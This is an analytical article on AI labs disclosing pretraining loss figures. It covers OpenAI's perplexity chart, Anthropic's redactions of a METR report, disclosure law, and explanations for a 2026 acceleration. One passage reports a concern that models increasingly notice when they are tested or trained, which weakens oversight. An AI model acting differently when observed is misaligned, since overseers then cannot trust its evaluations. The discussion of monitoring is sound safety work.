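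Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public. METR had the right to disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but it reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

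METR's report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny says the removed items included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. The main evidence left in public was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR was more confident than the public scores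 alone would justify, partly because it had evidence it could not show readers.

Nathan Calvin, who has worked on AI policy at the advocacy group Encode, strongly suspects that the redactions included loss figures, as he wrote in a post quoted by thezvi. His guess rests only on loss being an extremely natural thing to look at for the question METR was studying, and he says he has no private information. METR did see metrics on pretraining, and "intermediate measures" could easily include loss, but both phrases could also refer to other things. Anthropic published its own loss curve a month later, but that doesn't show whether loss figures had been redacted. The company may have changed its mind about them, or it may have redacted something more revealing, such as the computation behind each one.

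Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to seek the full version of METR's report. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined on 4 December to provide either the unredacted report or the omitted information, calling it highly commercially sensitive. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and described the redactions as a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

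In a same-day reply also titled *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic had argued about what would happen if competitors read the material, and Byrne pointed out that a committee can read a document without publishing it.

### Trade secrets and disclosure laws

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The EU's definition is similar. An unpublished loss figure would probably qualify, since rivals could use it in the ways described above and cannot calculate it without the base model and the test text. A company can normally show the figure to an evaluator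 who has promised confidentiality without losing protection, but publishing it ends the protection. OpenAI can no longer claim its published losses as trade secrets, although it can still claim the methods behind them.

California's SB 53, as enacted, does not require developers to disclose loss, though they might choose to mention it in the documents the law does require. Since the law took effect in January 2026, a developer releasing a new frontier model must publish a report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the kinds of output it produces. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments to that report, publish a safety framework, and send summaries of the risks from using their models internally to the state.

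SB 53 also lets developers redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. These rules did not govern METR's report, which Anthropic took part in voluntarily.

The law's duty to publish a report at release may also not apply to some of the strongest models on the market. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, often much less.

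The EU's AI Act requires more disclosure, but most of it is private. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation of the training process, the main design choices and the computation used, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also document their evaluations and the results. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. It does not mention loss. The AI Office could perhaps obtain the loss as an evaluation result, or by requesting further information that it needs to check compliance, but officials would then have to protect any trade secrets they received.

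The public gets a summary of the training content, which need not include any measure of performance. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, but they may remove sensitive commercial information. A company can therefore comply with both the California and EU rules without publishing a loss figure.

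### Whether the secrecy is justified

The argument against secrecy is that it prevents people outside these companies from judging how fast AI is progressing. Cotra and Denain reported the sevenfold acceleration just two days after OpenAI published its figures. Nobody could have calculated that number from the models' release dates and benchmark scores, which were already public. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about Anthropic's capability index. With only the public models, one could argue that there had been a single jump and otherwise no change in pace, but the scores of unreleased models in METR's report made this hard to maintain.

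Companies' own summaries are a poor substitute for the data. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its researchers significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Many readers of the public statement would have inferred a lower number than the company's own estimate, even though the statement was not false.

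It is less clear how much difference more data would make. Mowshowitz had already expected a speedup of about this size, and thinks others could have predicted it from public evidence. But Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who follows this question closely, had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If specialists differ that much, a legislator is unlikely to be able to estimate the speedup from product launches.

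The argument for secrecy is that publication may speed up the companies that are behind. McCandlish defended the redactions on this ground in a post that Brinsa cites from the Associated Press, but conceded that they made METR's work harder to check. For anyone who believes, as Anthropic says it does, that AI development is already moving dangerously fast, this is a safety argument as well as a commercial one. The argument is also convenient for a company with secrets to protect, and Byrne wrote that it reinforces concerns that such companies put competition ahead of public safety.

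The argument for secrecy is much stronger for some kinds of information than for others. A rival that saw estimates of how much each algorithmic change helped, or an account of the bottlenecks a company had found, could quickly redirect its researchers. A dated loss curve would mostly show the rival how far behind it is. That might still speed up development, since a company that discovers it is behind may spend more, but the rival would still have to do the research itself.

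A company can also publish a curve in a form that helps the public more than competitors. thezvi argues that scores need not be comparable between companies at first, because what matters most is how each company's models change over time. A company could even multiply all its losses by a secret constant. This would not change Cotra and Denain's factor of seven, but it would make it much harder for rivals to tell how far behind they were.

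A company could also wait until a model is on sale before publishing its loss, so that rivals get no advance notice of the product. But the public would then learn about an acceleration late, when the company may already be using a stronger model to help build the next one.

Evaluators with inside access can see the figures earlier, as METR did, but they depend on the company for that access. METR noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

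## What OpenAI published on 22 November 2026

OpenAI's post published loss figures without going through an evaluator. In it, Pachocki argues that prediction underlies most of what AI can do, shows the chart, and asks other AI companies to agree on limits.

Pachocki writes that most of the techniques used to build modern AI draw on the base model, though from a distance AI can look like older software, with many techniques that each target a particular ability. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) reports that Pachocki calls the base model "an alien mind" and attributes most of AI's hard-to-predict abilities to better prediction during pretraining. If that is right, a chart of how well base models predict is about as close as one can get to a chart of overall AI progress.

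### The chart and its values

Each point on the chart is one model, plotted by its log-perplexity and, for products, its release date. The newest model has no release date. OpenAI probably used its evaluation date instead, since Raschka captions the chart "by release or evaluation date".

Cotra and Denain count 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. Because they count models trained rather than released, the 13 probably include the unreleased one, which would leave 12 products. In their version of the chart, they draw the unreleased model as a hollow square and leave it out of the trend.

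Four of the values below come from *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. 机器之心 gives the values for the four models in between. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Anthropic's reply, lists the same four values and marks each as approximate.

| Model | Public release | Log-perplexity | Change from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.986 | +0.073 |
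| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.913 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 | −0.009 |
| o1 | September 2024 (preview) | about 0.904 | −0.009 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 0.876 | −0.037 |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 0.902 | −0.011 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | −0.152 |
| Unreleased model | none | 0.732 | −0.181 |

The chart begins with a large drop in loss from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The loss then hardly changes for almost three years, except for GPT-4.5, whose loss is clearly lower. o3 came out 25 months after GPT-4 with a loss only 0.011 lower, and thezvi sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The loss starts falling again with GPT-5.3. About two-thirds of the total drop from GPT-3.5 to the unreleased model came after o3.

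Log-perplexity may have fallen slowly at first. thezvi describes GPT-5.5 as scoring similarly to GPT-4.5, which would put it near 0.876. In that case, about a fifth of the drop from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra had happened by GPT-5.5, and the remaining 0.115 or so came afterward.

How sharp the bend looks depends on which earlier models are used for comparison. Between GPT-4 and o3, the loss fell by about 0.005 a year, and the 2026 pace of 0.156 a year is roughly 30 times that. This comparison leaves out GPT-4.5, which had the lowest loss of any model OpenAI had released by then. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by about 0.019 a year, and the 2026 pace is about eight times that. Cotra and Denain got a similar factor, seven, by fitting a line to all the models released before the bend.

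### Why several products share nearly one value

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are very different to use, but their points on the chart are almost level because a developer can build several products from one base model. The developer saves the model's parameters at the end of pretraining. It can post-train one copy into a chat assistant and, a year later, another into a reasoning model using newer methods. Both products have the same base model and therefore the same loss.

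GPT-4o and o1 fit this pattern, but o3's 0.902 is harder to interpret. Running the same model on the same text should give the same result, so even a difference of 0.002, if real, would mean that the base models differ. OpenAI might have briefly continued pretraining the old base on newer data, for example. Or the difference might only be an error from reading points off a chart.

Two quite different base models can also have almost the same loss. GPT-4o was smaller than GPT-4, yet its loss was slightly lower. A smaller model that predicts as well as a larger one is cheaper to run, and usually cheaper to train. So the flat stretch doesn't show that OpenAI had stopped getting better at pretraining, because the company may have used its improvements to lower costs instead of loss.

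This qualifies thezvi's reading of the chart, that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. That seems a fair account of why the products became more capable, but it gives too little credit to the pretraining researchers, whose work on efficiency would not appear on a chart of loss against date.

### The sample of OpenAI's code

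OpenAI tested every model on the same text, which 杨 describes as a fixed snapshot of internal data. If OpenAI had instead tested each model on the code its engineers were writing at the time, a lower loss might have meant only that the code had become more predictable.

OpenAI kept the sample out of training, but outsiders can't check how well this worked. Code is harder to keep out than a novel because engineers copy functions between projects and companies release some internal tools as open source. A search for exact matches would miss a copied function if somebody had renamed its variables.

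杨 and 自由時報 both describe the post in some detail, but neither gives the snapshot's date or its size in tokens. The date could affect the slope of the curve. If the snapshot is from around 2022, its contents have had four years to leak into public code, and the newest models have had the most chance to learn from the leaks. If it is from 2026, leaks matter less, but GPT-4 would have to predict calls to libraries that did not exist when OpenAI trained it. OpenAI's recent models might also have written some of the code, and they should be good at predicting their own style. All of these errors would make newer models look better than they are. An early date is perhaps more likely, since OpenAI has reportedly used held-out internal code since GPT-3.5, but it could also have rerun its old models on a newer sample.

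The sample's small size limits how finely anyone can read the chart. Most tokens in code carry almost no penalty and a few carry several nats, so assume that the penalty on a single token has a standard deviation of 1.8 nats (an invented but reasonable figure). The sampling error in the average is then 1.8/√n for a sample of n tokens, if the tokens are independent:

| Tokens in the sample | Sampling error in the average (nats) |
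|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.018 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 |

The error in the difference between two models is usually smaller, because both are tested on the same easy and hard tokens. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the drop of 0.143 from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, even with only 10,000 tokens. But with a sample that small, the 0.009 difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o might disappear if OpenAI repeated the test on different files. The formula also underestimates the error if the sample comes from a few projects, because tokens from the same project resemble each other.

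According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the graph is a measurement artifact. thezvi doubts this but thinks it is possible. The switch of tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could have caused such an artifact. If GPT-4o's tokens are 5% longer on this code and OpenAI did not correct for it, its 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.861 in GPT-4's units. GPT-4o would then have improved on GPT-4 by 0.052 rather than 0.009, and the curve would drop at the start of the stretch that now looks flat.

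The steep fall is much harder to explain this way. Astra's loss is 16% lower than o3's, so its tokens would have to be about 16% shorter for units alone to account for the difference. The switch to GPT-4o's tokenizer enlarged the vocabulary, which tends to make tokens longer.

### What the chart leaves out

Raschka would like to see the same plot with training computation on the horizontal axis, as in OpenAI's 2023 graph of GPT-4's loss, which had no dates. The 2026 chart shows dates but not computation, so a reader cannot tell whether the latest models have improved on the old scaling law or simply moved further along it by using more computation. Nor can a reader tell how much more computation the next drop of the same size would require.

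The chart also leaves out the size of the models, so a reader cannot work out how much OpenAI's efficiency improved during the flat stretch. Size would also help show whether a model with a low loss is too expensive, as GPT-4.5 was. The unreleased model, with a loss of 0.732, could be one that OpenAI can sell to everyone or one that costs too much for most uses.

OpenAI also left out the training data, and in particular how much of it was code. Raschka expects some future gains to come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to put in the training mix. If DeepMind's formula applied to code alone with an exponent of 0.3, and limited data added 0.15 to a model's loss on code (both numbers are invented), doubling the amount of code would cut that 0.15 by 19%, or about 0.028. That is nearly the whole gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the unreleased model. A model could improve this much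 on OpenAI's test without getting any better at law or medicine.

A second curve on ordinary prose would help rule this out. Ivanov found that losses on code and on web text are correlated across open models, which is mildly reassuring, but the developers of those models were not choosing their training data with OpenAI's internal code in mind.

Release dates are a poor guide to when OpenAI trained its models. The company said that GPT-3.5 finished training in early 2022 and GPT-4 in August 2022. ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, came out at the end of November 2022, and GPT-4 followed in mid-March 2023. The releases were therefore three and a half months apart, but the training runs ended about half a year apart. The pace of progress would look nearly twice as fast if calculated from the release dates instead of the training dates. Such delays need not distort a trend over several years, but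 they could matter a good deal over the nine or ten months of the steep fall.

Finally, the last point on the chart shows what OpenAI had internally in November 2026, while the earlier points show only models it had decided to sell, though it presumably had unreleased models in those years too. This makes the end of the curve look steeper than it would if OpenAI had plotted the same kind of model for every year. Cotra and Denain avoid this problem by leaving the last point out of their trend.

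### Why Pachocki published the figures

Pachocki considers the need for shared safety measures urgent enough to outweigh the help to competitors. In the post, the word "shared" links to *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Dario Amodei, the CEO of OpenAI's main rival.

The urgency comes from a forecast reported by 自由時報: Pachocki thinks that AI could greatly speed up the development of its successors as early as 2027, and that methods for understanding and monitoring models may not keep up. Part of the reasoning, according to 杨, is that AI systems have begun to suggest ideas for pretraining algorithms, and that a rapid series of basic breakthroughs could follow even if people remain involved in the research. Models are also likely to become better at noticing when someone is testing or training them, which makes existing methods of checking their behavior less reliable.

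The forecast is based partly on an analogy with mathematics, where AI has already helped to solve hard problems. Pachocki expects that something similar could happen in deep learning. The analogy is reasonable but imperfect, because checking a proof takes little computation compared with testing an idea about pretraining, which may work in a small model and fail in a large one. Even if AI produces good ideas very quickly, a shortage of computation for experiments could slow the breakthroughs.

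OpenAI also gained from publishing, because the chart showed customers and investors that its pretraining was going well and that it had a better base model in reserve. The stated reason may still have been sincere, but this makes the decision less of a sacrifice. Still, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus was impressed by how much OpenAI had been publishing, and thezvi cites Tenobrus as confirming that this disclosure had a real downside for OpenAI.

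### The proposal for common limits

Pachocki wants companies to adopt common limits on development, based on perplexity and other measures that can be compared across companies. In Kaplan's summary, each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. 杨 gives one possible milestone, a new generation of tools for monitoring a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. Companies would first have to publish more figures and find a way to compare them. 机器之心 lists Pachocki's reasons for basing the limits on perplexity: it sums up a broad range of abilities in one number, saturates less easily than ordinary benchmarks, may give warning of abilities nobody has tested for, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. The post sets no numerical limit. 自由時報 notes that Pachocki's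 range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a guess about where new abilities may appear, not a proposed limit.

杨 describes four weaknesses in the metric that the post acknowledges. Companies measure perplexity on different data, so their figures are hard to compare. It doesn't correspond directly to success at real tasks. Chain-of-thought reasoning and other products of post-training can make a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible loss on the text, and small drops near that floor may bring large gains in intelligence. This makes choosing a limit difficult, because equal drops on the chart may represent very different amounts of progress.

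Ivanov tried to estimate how much the third weakness would matter. Among open reasoning models whose base models had equal perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, freezing perplexity would at most halve the speed of AI progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would, especially since companies under such a limit would put much more effort into post-training, which would presumably make the slowdown smaller.

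### First reactions

Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, called the post "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile" and said he hoped the field could agree on common limits. He connected it to the White House Accords, under which AI companies had agreed to set safety standards and best practices.

Ajeya Cotra was very glad OpenAI had published the figures and hoped other companies would do the same. She thought perplexity was a natural thing to track and set limits on under many possible schemes for slowing AI development. Tenobrus was unsure it was exactly the right metric but thought it much better than training compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seemed to come from using compute more efficiently.

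A year earlier, Raschka had described pretraining as boring but not plateauing, and thought the chart supported this view. The lower loss of the much larger GPT-4.5 does support it, even though most of the points from 2023 to 2025 are nearly level.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has often criticized the company, thanked it for sharing the information and added, "More than Anthropic did!" thezvi called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures and wrote that Anthropic should explain why if it considered perplexity a poor metric.

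## Why the loss has fallen faster since early 2026

The evidence so far suggests that OpenAI's loss has fallen faster since early 2026 because the company completed overdue work on pretraining, done mostly by people, and then did larger training runs. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure how much each part contributed. The faster fall could also mean that AI has started to speed up its own development, which would matter much more for forecasts of 2027.

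### METR's two-segment line

Cotra and Denain, working with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight segments to OpenAI's points, with a break in February 2026:

L = L_b + 0.022 × (years before the break)

L = L_b − 0.156 × (years after the break)

Here L_b is the height of the line at the break. The slope after the break is 7.1 times the slope before it. The fit leaves out the unreleased model. Including it would have made the later segment even steeper, because OpenAI already had it in the month it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

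If the line passes through Astra's 0.761, L_b is about 0.88, and the loss fell by about 0.117 in nine months. At the old pace, that drop would have taken more than five years.

The factor of seven is approximate. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR gives a range of about four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted. GPT-3.5 is one reason for caution. The loss fell by less than 0.1 over the whole earlier segment, and 0.073 of that came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The earlier rate of 0.022 a year therefore averages one large early drop with nearly three years in which the loss barely changed.

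The loss may not have fallen steadily in the later segment either. If thezvi read the chart correctly, GPT-5.5's loss was near 0.876. *OpenAI又想叫暂停* (苏, 2026) puts the GPT-6 generation below 0.8. The loss would then have fallen by at least 0.076 between those two generations, perhaps in a single step. Each new base model produces a step on the chart, and with so few steps, a couple of large ones close together are hard to distinguish from a steady decline.

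We can also measure the acceleration using only the models that set a record. GPT-4.5 reached 0.876 in February 2025, a year before the break, and GPT-4o and o3 never matched it. The loss fell by about 0.019 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and about 0.068 a year from GPT-4.5 to Astra. That is about three and a half times as fast, just below METR's range. The acceleration is still large, but this comparison starts from an expensive model that OpenAI withdrew rather than the cheaper ones it kept selling.

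### The loss floor makes the break larger

A fixed loss floor should flatten the curve as models approach it, which is the opposite of what happened in 2026.

To see how much this matters, write the loss as L = E + kC^(−α), where E is the floor and C is effective compute. If the loss is falling by s a year, effective compute is growing at a continuous rate of

g = s / (α(L − E))

The exponent α is unknown, but it cancels when one compares two periods. Taking a loss of 0.90 as typical before the break and 0.80 as typical after it, the acceleration in effective compute is

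7.1 × (0.90 − E) / (0.80 − E)

| Assumed floor | Share of removable loss lost per year, before | Share lost per year, after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 19.5% | 8.0 |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 31% | 8.5 |
| 0.6 | 7.3% | 78% | 10.6 |

(The shares are rates at a single moment, so 78% a year doesn't mean that the loss would fall that far in twelve months.)

The floor also affects which part of the curve is hard to explain. Suppose α is 0.1, an invented but reasonable value. With no floor, effective compute would have roughly doubled in the three years before the break and quadrupled in the nine months after it. Doubling in three years is extraordinarily slow, but quadrupling in nine months is not extraordinary for a company that is improving its methods and building data centers. With a floor of 0.6, effective compute would have grown about 8 times before the break and 235 times after it, and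 the recent growth would be harder to explain.

All of this assumes that the floor is constant, but it might not be, because it depends on how much context the model has. If OpenAI gave its newer models more of the surrounding code during the test, the floor would have dropped for those models, and the longer context would explain some of the break.

### Larger runs and a backlog of research

The best-supported explanation comes from *gw's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, where gw argues that public information already accounts for most of the break. According to gw, it was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. A model known as Spud then arrived around March 2026, almost exactly when METR's line bends. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

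gw guesses from the labels on OpenAI's chart that five or six months separated Spud from Astra. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so OpenAI had time to fix whatever had gone wrong, apply two years of accumulated improvements, and then do a few larger runs, which may have overlapped. OpenAI would also have had more computing capacity than its earlier base models had used. gw doesn't claim this is definitely what happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and thinks METR should have included it.

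The size of the fall is compatible with this. Under the 2020 scaling law for web text, loss falls as the 0.050 power of compute, with no minimum, so a drop from 0.878 to 0.761 would take about 17 times as much compute. OpenAI had room for such an increase because GPT-4o was smaller than GPT-4, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If better methods were equivalent to a fourfold increase in compute, the larger runs would have needed only about four times as much compute. Code may have a different exponent, and a minimum loss above zero would raise these numbers considerably.

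GPT-4.5 doesn't fit well with the claim that scaling had failed. Its loss did fall, and the staff who trained it spoke as though the scaling laws had held. The failure may have been commercial, or it may have happened in later runs that the public never saw. Either way, OpenAI had already reached a loss of about 0.88 in early 2025, but it had no way to reach that loss, or a lower one, at a cost it could pass on to customers.

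According to Techkoll, METR wrote in an update to its post that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, and that this may be partly because Anthropic's had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This also fits, because a company that hadn't fallen behind would have had less catching up to do.

Pachocki's account, as 苏 reports it, is close to gw's. Pachocki attributes this year's faster fall mainly to long-running research and investment in computing, and says automation by AI has contributed less so far. He has seen the internal figures, and because he was arguing for urgent limits, he had a motive to exaggerate automation's effect so far. That makes his modest estimate more believable, though he gives no percentage.

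If the backlog explanation is right, the steep slope should not last. Between GPT-4 and Astra, the loss fell by an average of 0.041 a year, counting both the flat years and the steep months. At that rate, OpenAI would take about nine months to go from the unreleased model's 0.732 to 0.70, the top of the range where Pachocki expects new abilities. At METR's later slope, it would take about eleven weeks. We can't tell from the backlog explanation which estimate is more accurate, because the two years of stored-up research may not have run out yet, and nothing about the unreleased model suggests that it had by November.

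### Better data, or more code

Some of the accumulated research was probably about data. The best public evidence on how much data matters comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han. They took a published model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of the two. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The datasets run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection that a trained classifier had filtered for quality.

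The researchers compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, and repeated runs to reduce the noise. They could not use loss on one fixed text, because a model will do well on a text that happens to resemble its training data. By 2025, newer data had made training 12.0 times as efficient, and newer recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two kinds of improvement were almost independent, and adding their separate effects accounted for 88% of the variation in scores.

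Multiplying the two factors gives about a 44-fold improvement over six years, or a little under a doubling each year. That pace does not look like a sudden break, but Patel and Han compared public recipes, and a company that saved up several years of such improvements could apply them all in one run.

Their main result is for a very small training run of 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than the 10^26 threshold for a frontier model in California's law. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 operations will train a model of about 290 million parameters, a fifth the size of GPT-2, on 6 billion tokens.

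Patel and Han give good reasons to doubt that the 12-to-3.7 split holds for large models. A small model has little capacity to waste, so careful filtering helps it a great deal, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and training on the same text dozens of times works worse than using a bigger, messier collection. The leading companies train on up to 100 times as much data as Chinchilla's ratio recommends, to get smaller models that are cheaper to run, so losing text to filtering is a serious problem for them.

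More importantly for OpenAI's curve, they think the main benefit of better model recipes was to make very large runs possible. As runs grow, training becomes unstable and memory or network capacity runs out. Many of the best-known innovations reduce these problems, which barely arise at 10^19 operations, so the experiment shows little benefit from them. If OpenAI's trouble before Spud was that large runs broke down, a fix could have produced a lot of progress quickly without showing up in any small experiment.

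OpenAI may instead have trained on more code, but that alone would not lower the loss much. In the earlier illustration, which used invented figures, doubling the code lowered the loss by 0.028, and OpenAI would have needed about 155 times as much code to lower it by the full 0.117. OpenAI could also have improved the quality of the code or generated new examples with its own models, but Patel and Han did not test synthetic data. A change in the data mix could explain part of the fall from GPT-5.5 to Astra, but that part would not interest anyone who cares about general intelligence.

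### AI-assisted research

To have caused most of the acceleration, AI would have had to speed up pretraining research enormously. METR's October 2026 estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, from all causes. Even if OpenAI's agents alone had doubled the speed of its pretraining research, other causes would have to explain a further factor of about 3.5.

The timing is also a problem for the idea that AI assistance caused the break. In *dprkay's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, dprkay (2026) guesses that algorithmic improvements take three to six months to show up in pretraining, so agents would have had to be doing a lot of useful pretraining research between August and November 2025. dprkay reads an earlier OpenAI chart as showing that the heaviest users' spending on AI doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026. By then a researcher at the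 90th percentile was using $7,500 worth of tokens a day, although the real cost to OpenAI may be a tenth of that. With the same three-to-six-month delay, the benefit of this increase would reach pretraining between October 2026 and February 2027. It may have helped a little with Astra and could matter more for later models.

Four days before publishing the curve, OpenAI released *Research acceleration* (2026), which measures how much its staff use coding agents, what this costs relative to human labor and how researchers spend their time. Its measures of results are lines of code changed, the number of experiments and OpenAI's scores on a capability index. These are too broad to show how much the agents contributed to the lower loss. A researcher can run twice as many experiments without finding a better way to pretrain a model, and index scores also rise with post-training.

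*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) draws a sceptical conclusion from the same report. Naam finds that the real research tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time are 1/33 as long as one would expect from the agents' benchmark scores. Between June and October 2026, the length of these tasks also grew far more slowly than popular forecasts implied. Agents could still have contributed a lot, because even one that handles only short tasks can save a researcher hours of waiting and debugging. But these findings make it harder to believe that agents were already running pretraining research on their own the winter before.

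Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, reached a similar view from other evidence. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he judges that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

People may have credited agents too quickly for an earlier speedup. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. People attributed the later change to coding agents, but nobody had said that about OpenAI's, because agents were then too weak. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's could not be the same reasoning-model speedup a year later. The argument concerns capability scores rather than loss, but the same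 caution applies to OpenAI's curve, because when one company speeds up sharply and another does not, the cause is more likely to be something that company did than a tool they both have.

AI assistance should explain more of the fall in loss as time goes on. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements in training data are of a kind that automated researchers could find by training a small model on each version of the data and keeping the version that works best. Automation may therefore be a major cause of the next fall, even if it turns out to have played a minor part in 2026.

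### The missing break in the capability indexes

If base models suddenly improved much faster, the finished products probably should have too. But two indexes that combine many benchmarks, Epoch's and METR's, show no break at the corresponding time. Techkoll reports that METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich examined this discrepancy in a note on 5 December.

The researchers suggest that a model's score depends at least on how well the base model predicts and how effectively the finished model uses extra output tokens, for example by writing out a long chain of reasoning. Better use of output tokens can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. The balance between the two factors has varied among OpenAI's models, and both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly. The researchers present this only as a possible explanation, and METR says it reviews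 such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

This explanation fits the years before 2026 well. OpenAI's index scores began rising faster in 2024 while its loss stayed flat, as one would expect if reasoning training was producing the gains. For 2026, it requires a coincidence. To keep the index on a straight line, the gains from output tokens would have had to slow down at about the time the gains from pretraining sped up, and by a similar amount.

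dprkay suspects that these indexes tend toward a straight line because people design new benchmarks in response to what models can do, and companies train models in response to the benchmarks. If so, an index could fail to show a real acceleration.

The indexes would also show no break if the loss on OpenAI's code had fallen for a narrow reason. Extra code in the training data would lower the loss without raising most benchmark scores much, and a flaw in the test could lower it without raising them at all. The indexes therefore count somewhat against the view that OpenAI's base models became generally more intelligent seven times faster, but they can't show which of the other explanations is right.

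### Could the test have created the break?

Toby Ord is concerned that the curve's shape is an artifact, and different flaws would affect different parts of it.

The change of tokenizer came nearly two years before the break, so it could only have made the first segment look too flat. If the newer tokens are 5% longer and OpenAI did not correct for this, converting the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 losses to the newer units would steepen that segment from 0.022 to about 0.04 a year. The acceleration would then fall from seven times to about four, which is still a clear break.

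Test code would have to leak into the training data extensively to cause the break. If Astra had memorized the leaked part of the sample so well that its loss there was only 0.1, about 15% of the sample would have had to leak to explain the whole fall of 0.117, and a leak that big would be hard to overlook. A smaller leak could still exaggerate the fall, especially if it lowered the loss only slightly for GPT-4o but a lot for a much larger successor.

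If OpenAI collected the sample recently, model-written code could be a substantial problem. Such code has become common on the web, so a base model trained in 2026 was trained on far more of it than GPT-4 was. The newer model would predict that style better without necessarily understanding programs better. If half the sample were model-written and the loss on human-written code had not improved, the loss on the model-written half would have had to fall by about 0.23. A difference that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one is plausible.

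Anthropic's curve is some evidence against all of these, because it uses different data and also seems to have steepened in 2026. A flaw peculiar to OpenAI's sample would not steepen Anthropic's curve, although both companies' samples could contain model-written code. Artifacts probably make the acceleration look bigger than it was, but it would take several of them together to account for all of it.

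### Measurements that would separate the explanations

Cotra and Denain's post discusses what additional data would help to interpret the curve. The most useful would probably be the plot of loss against training computation that Raschka requested. Newer models on the line through OpenAI's older models would suggest that the loss fell faster because of bigger training runs, while models well below the line would suggest better methods or data.

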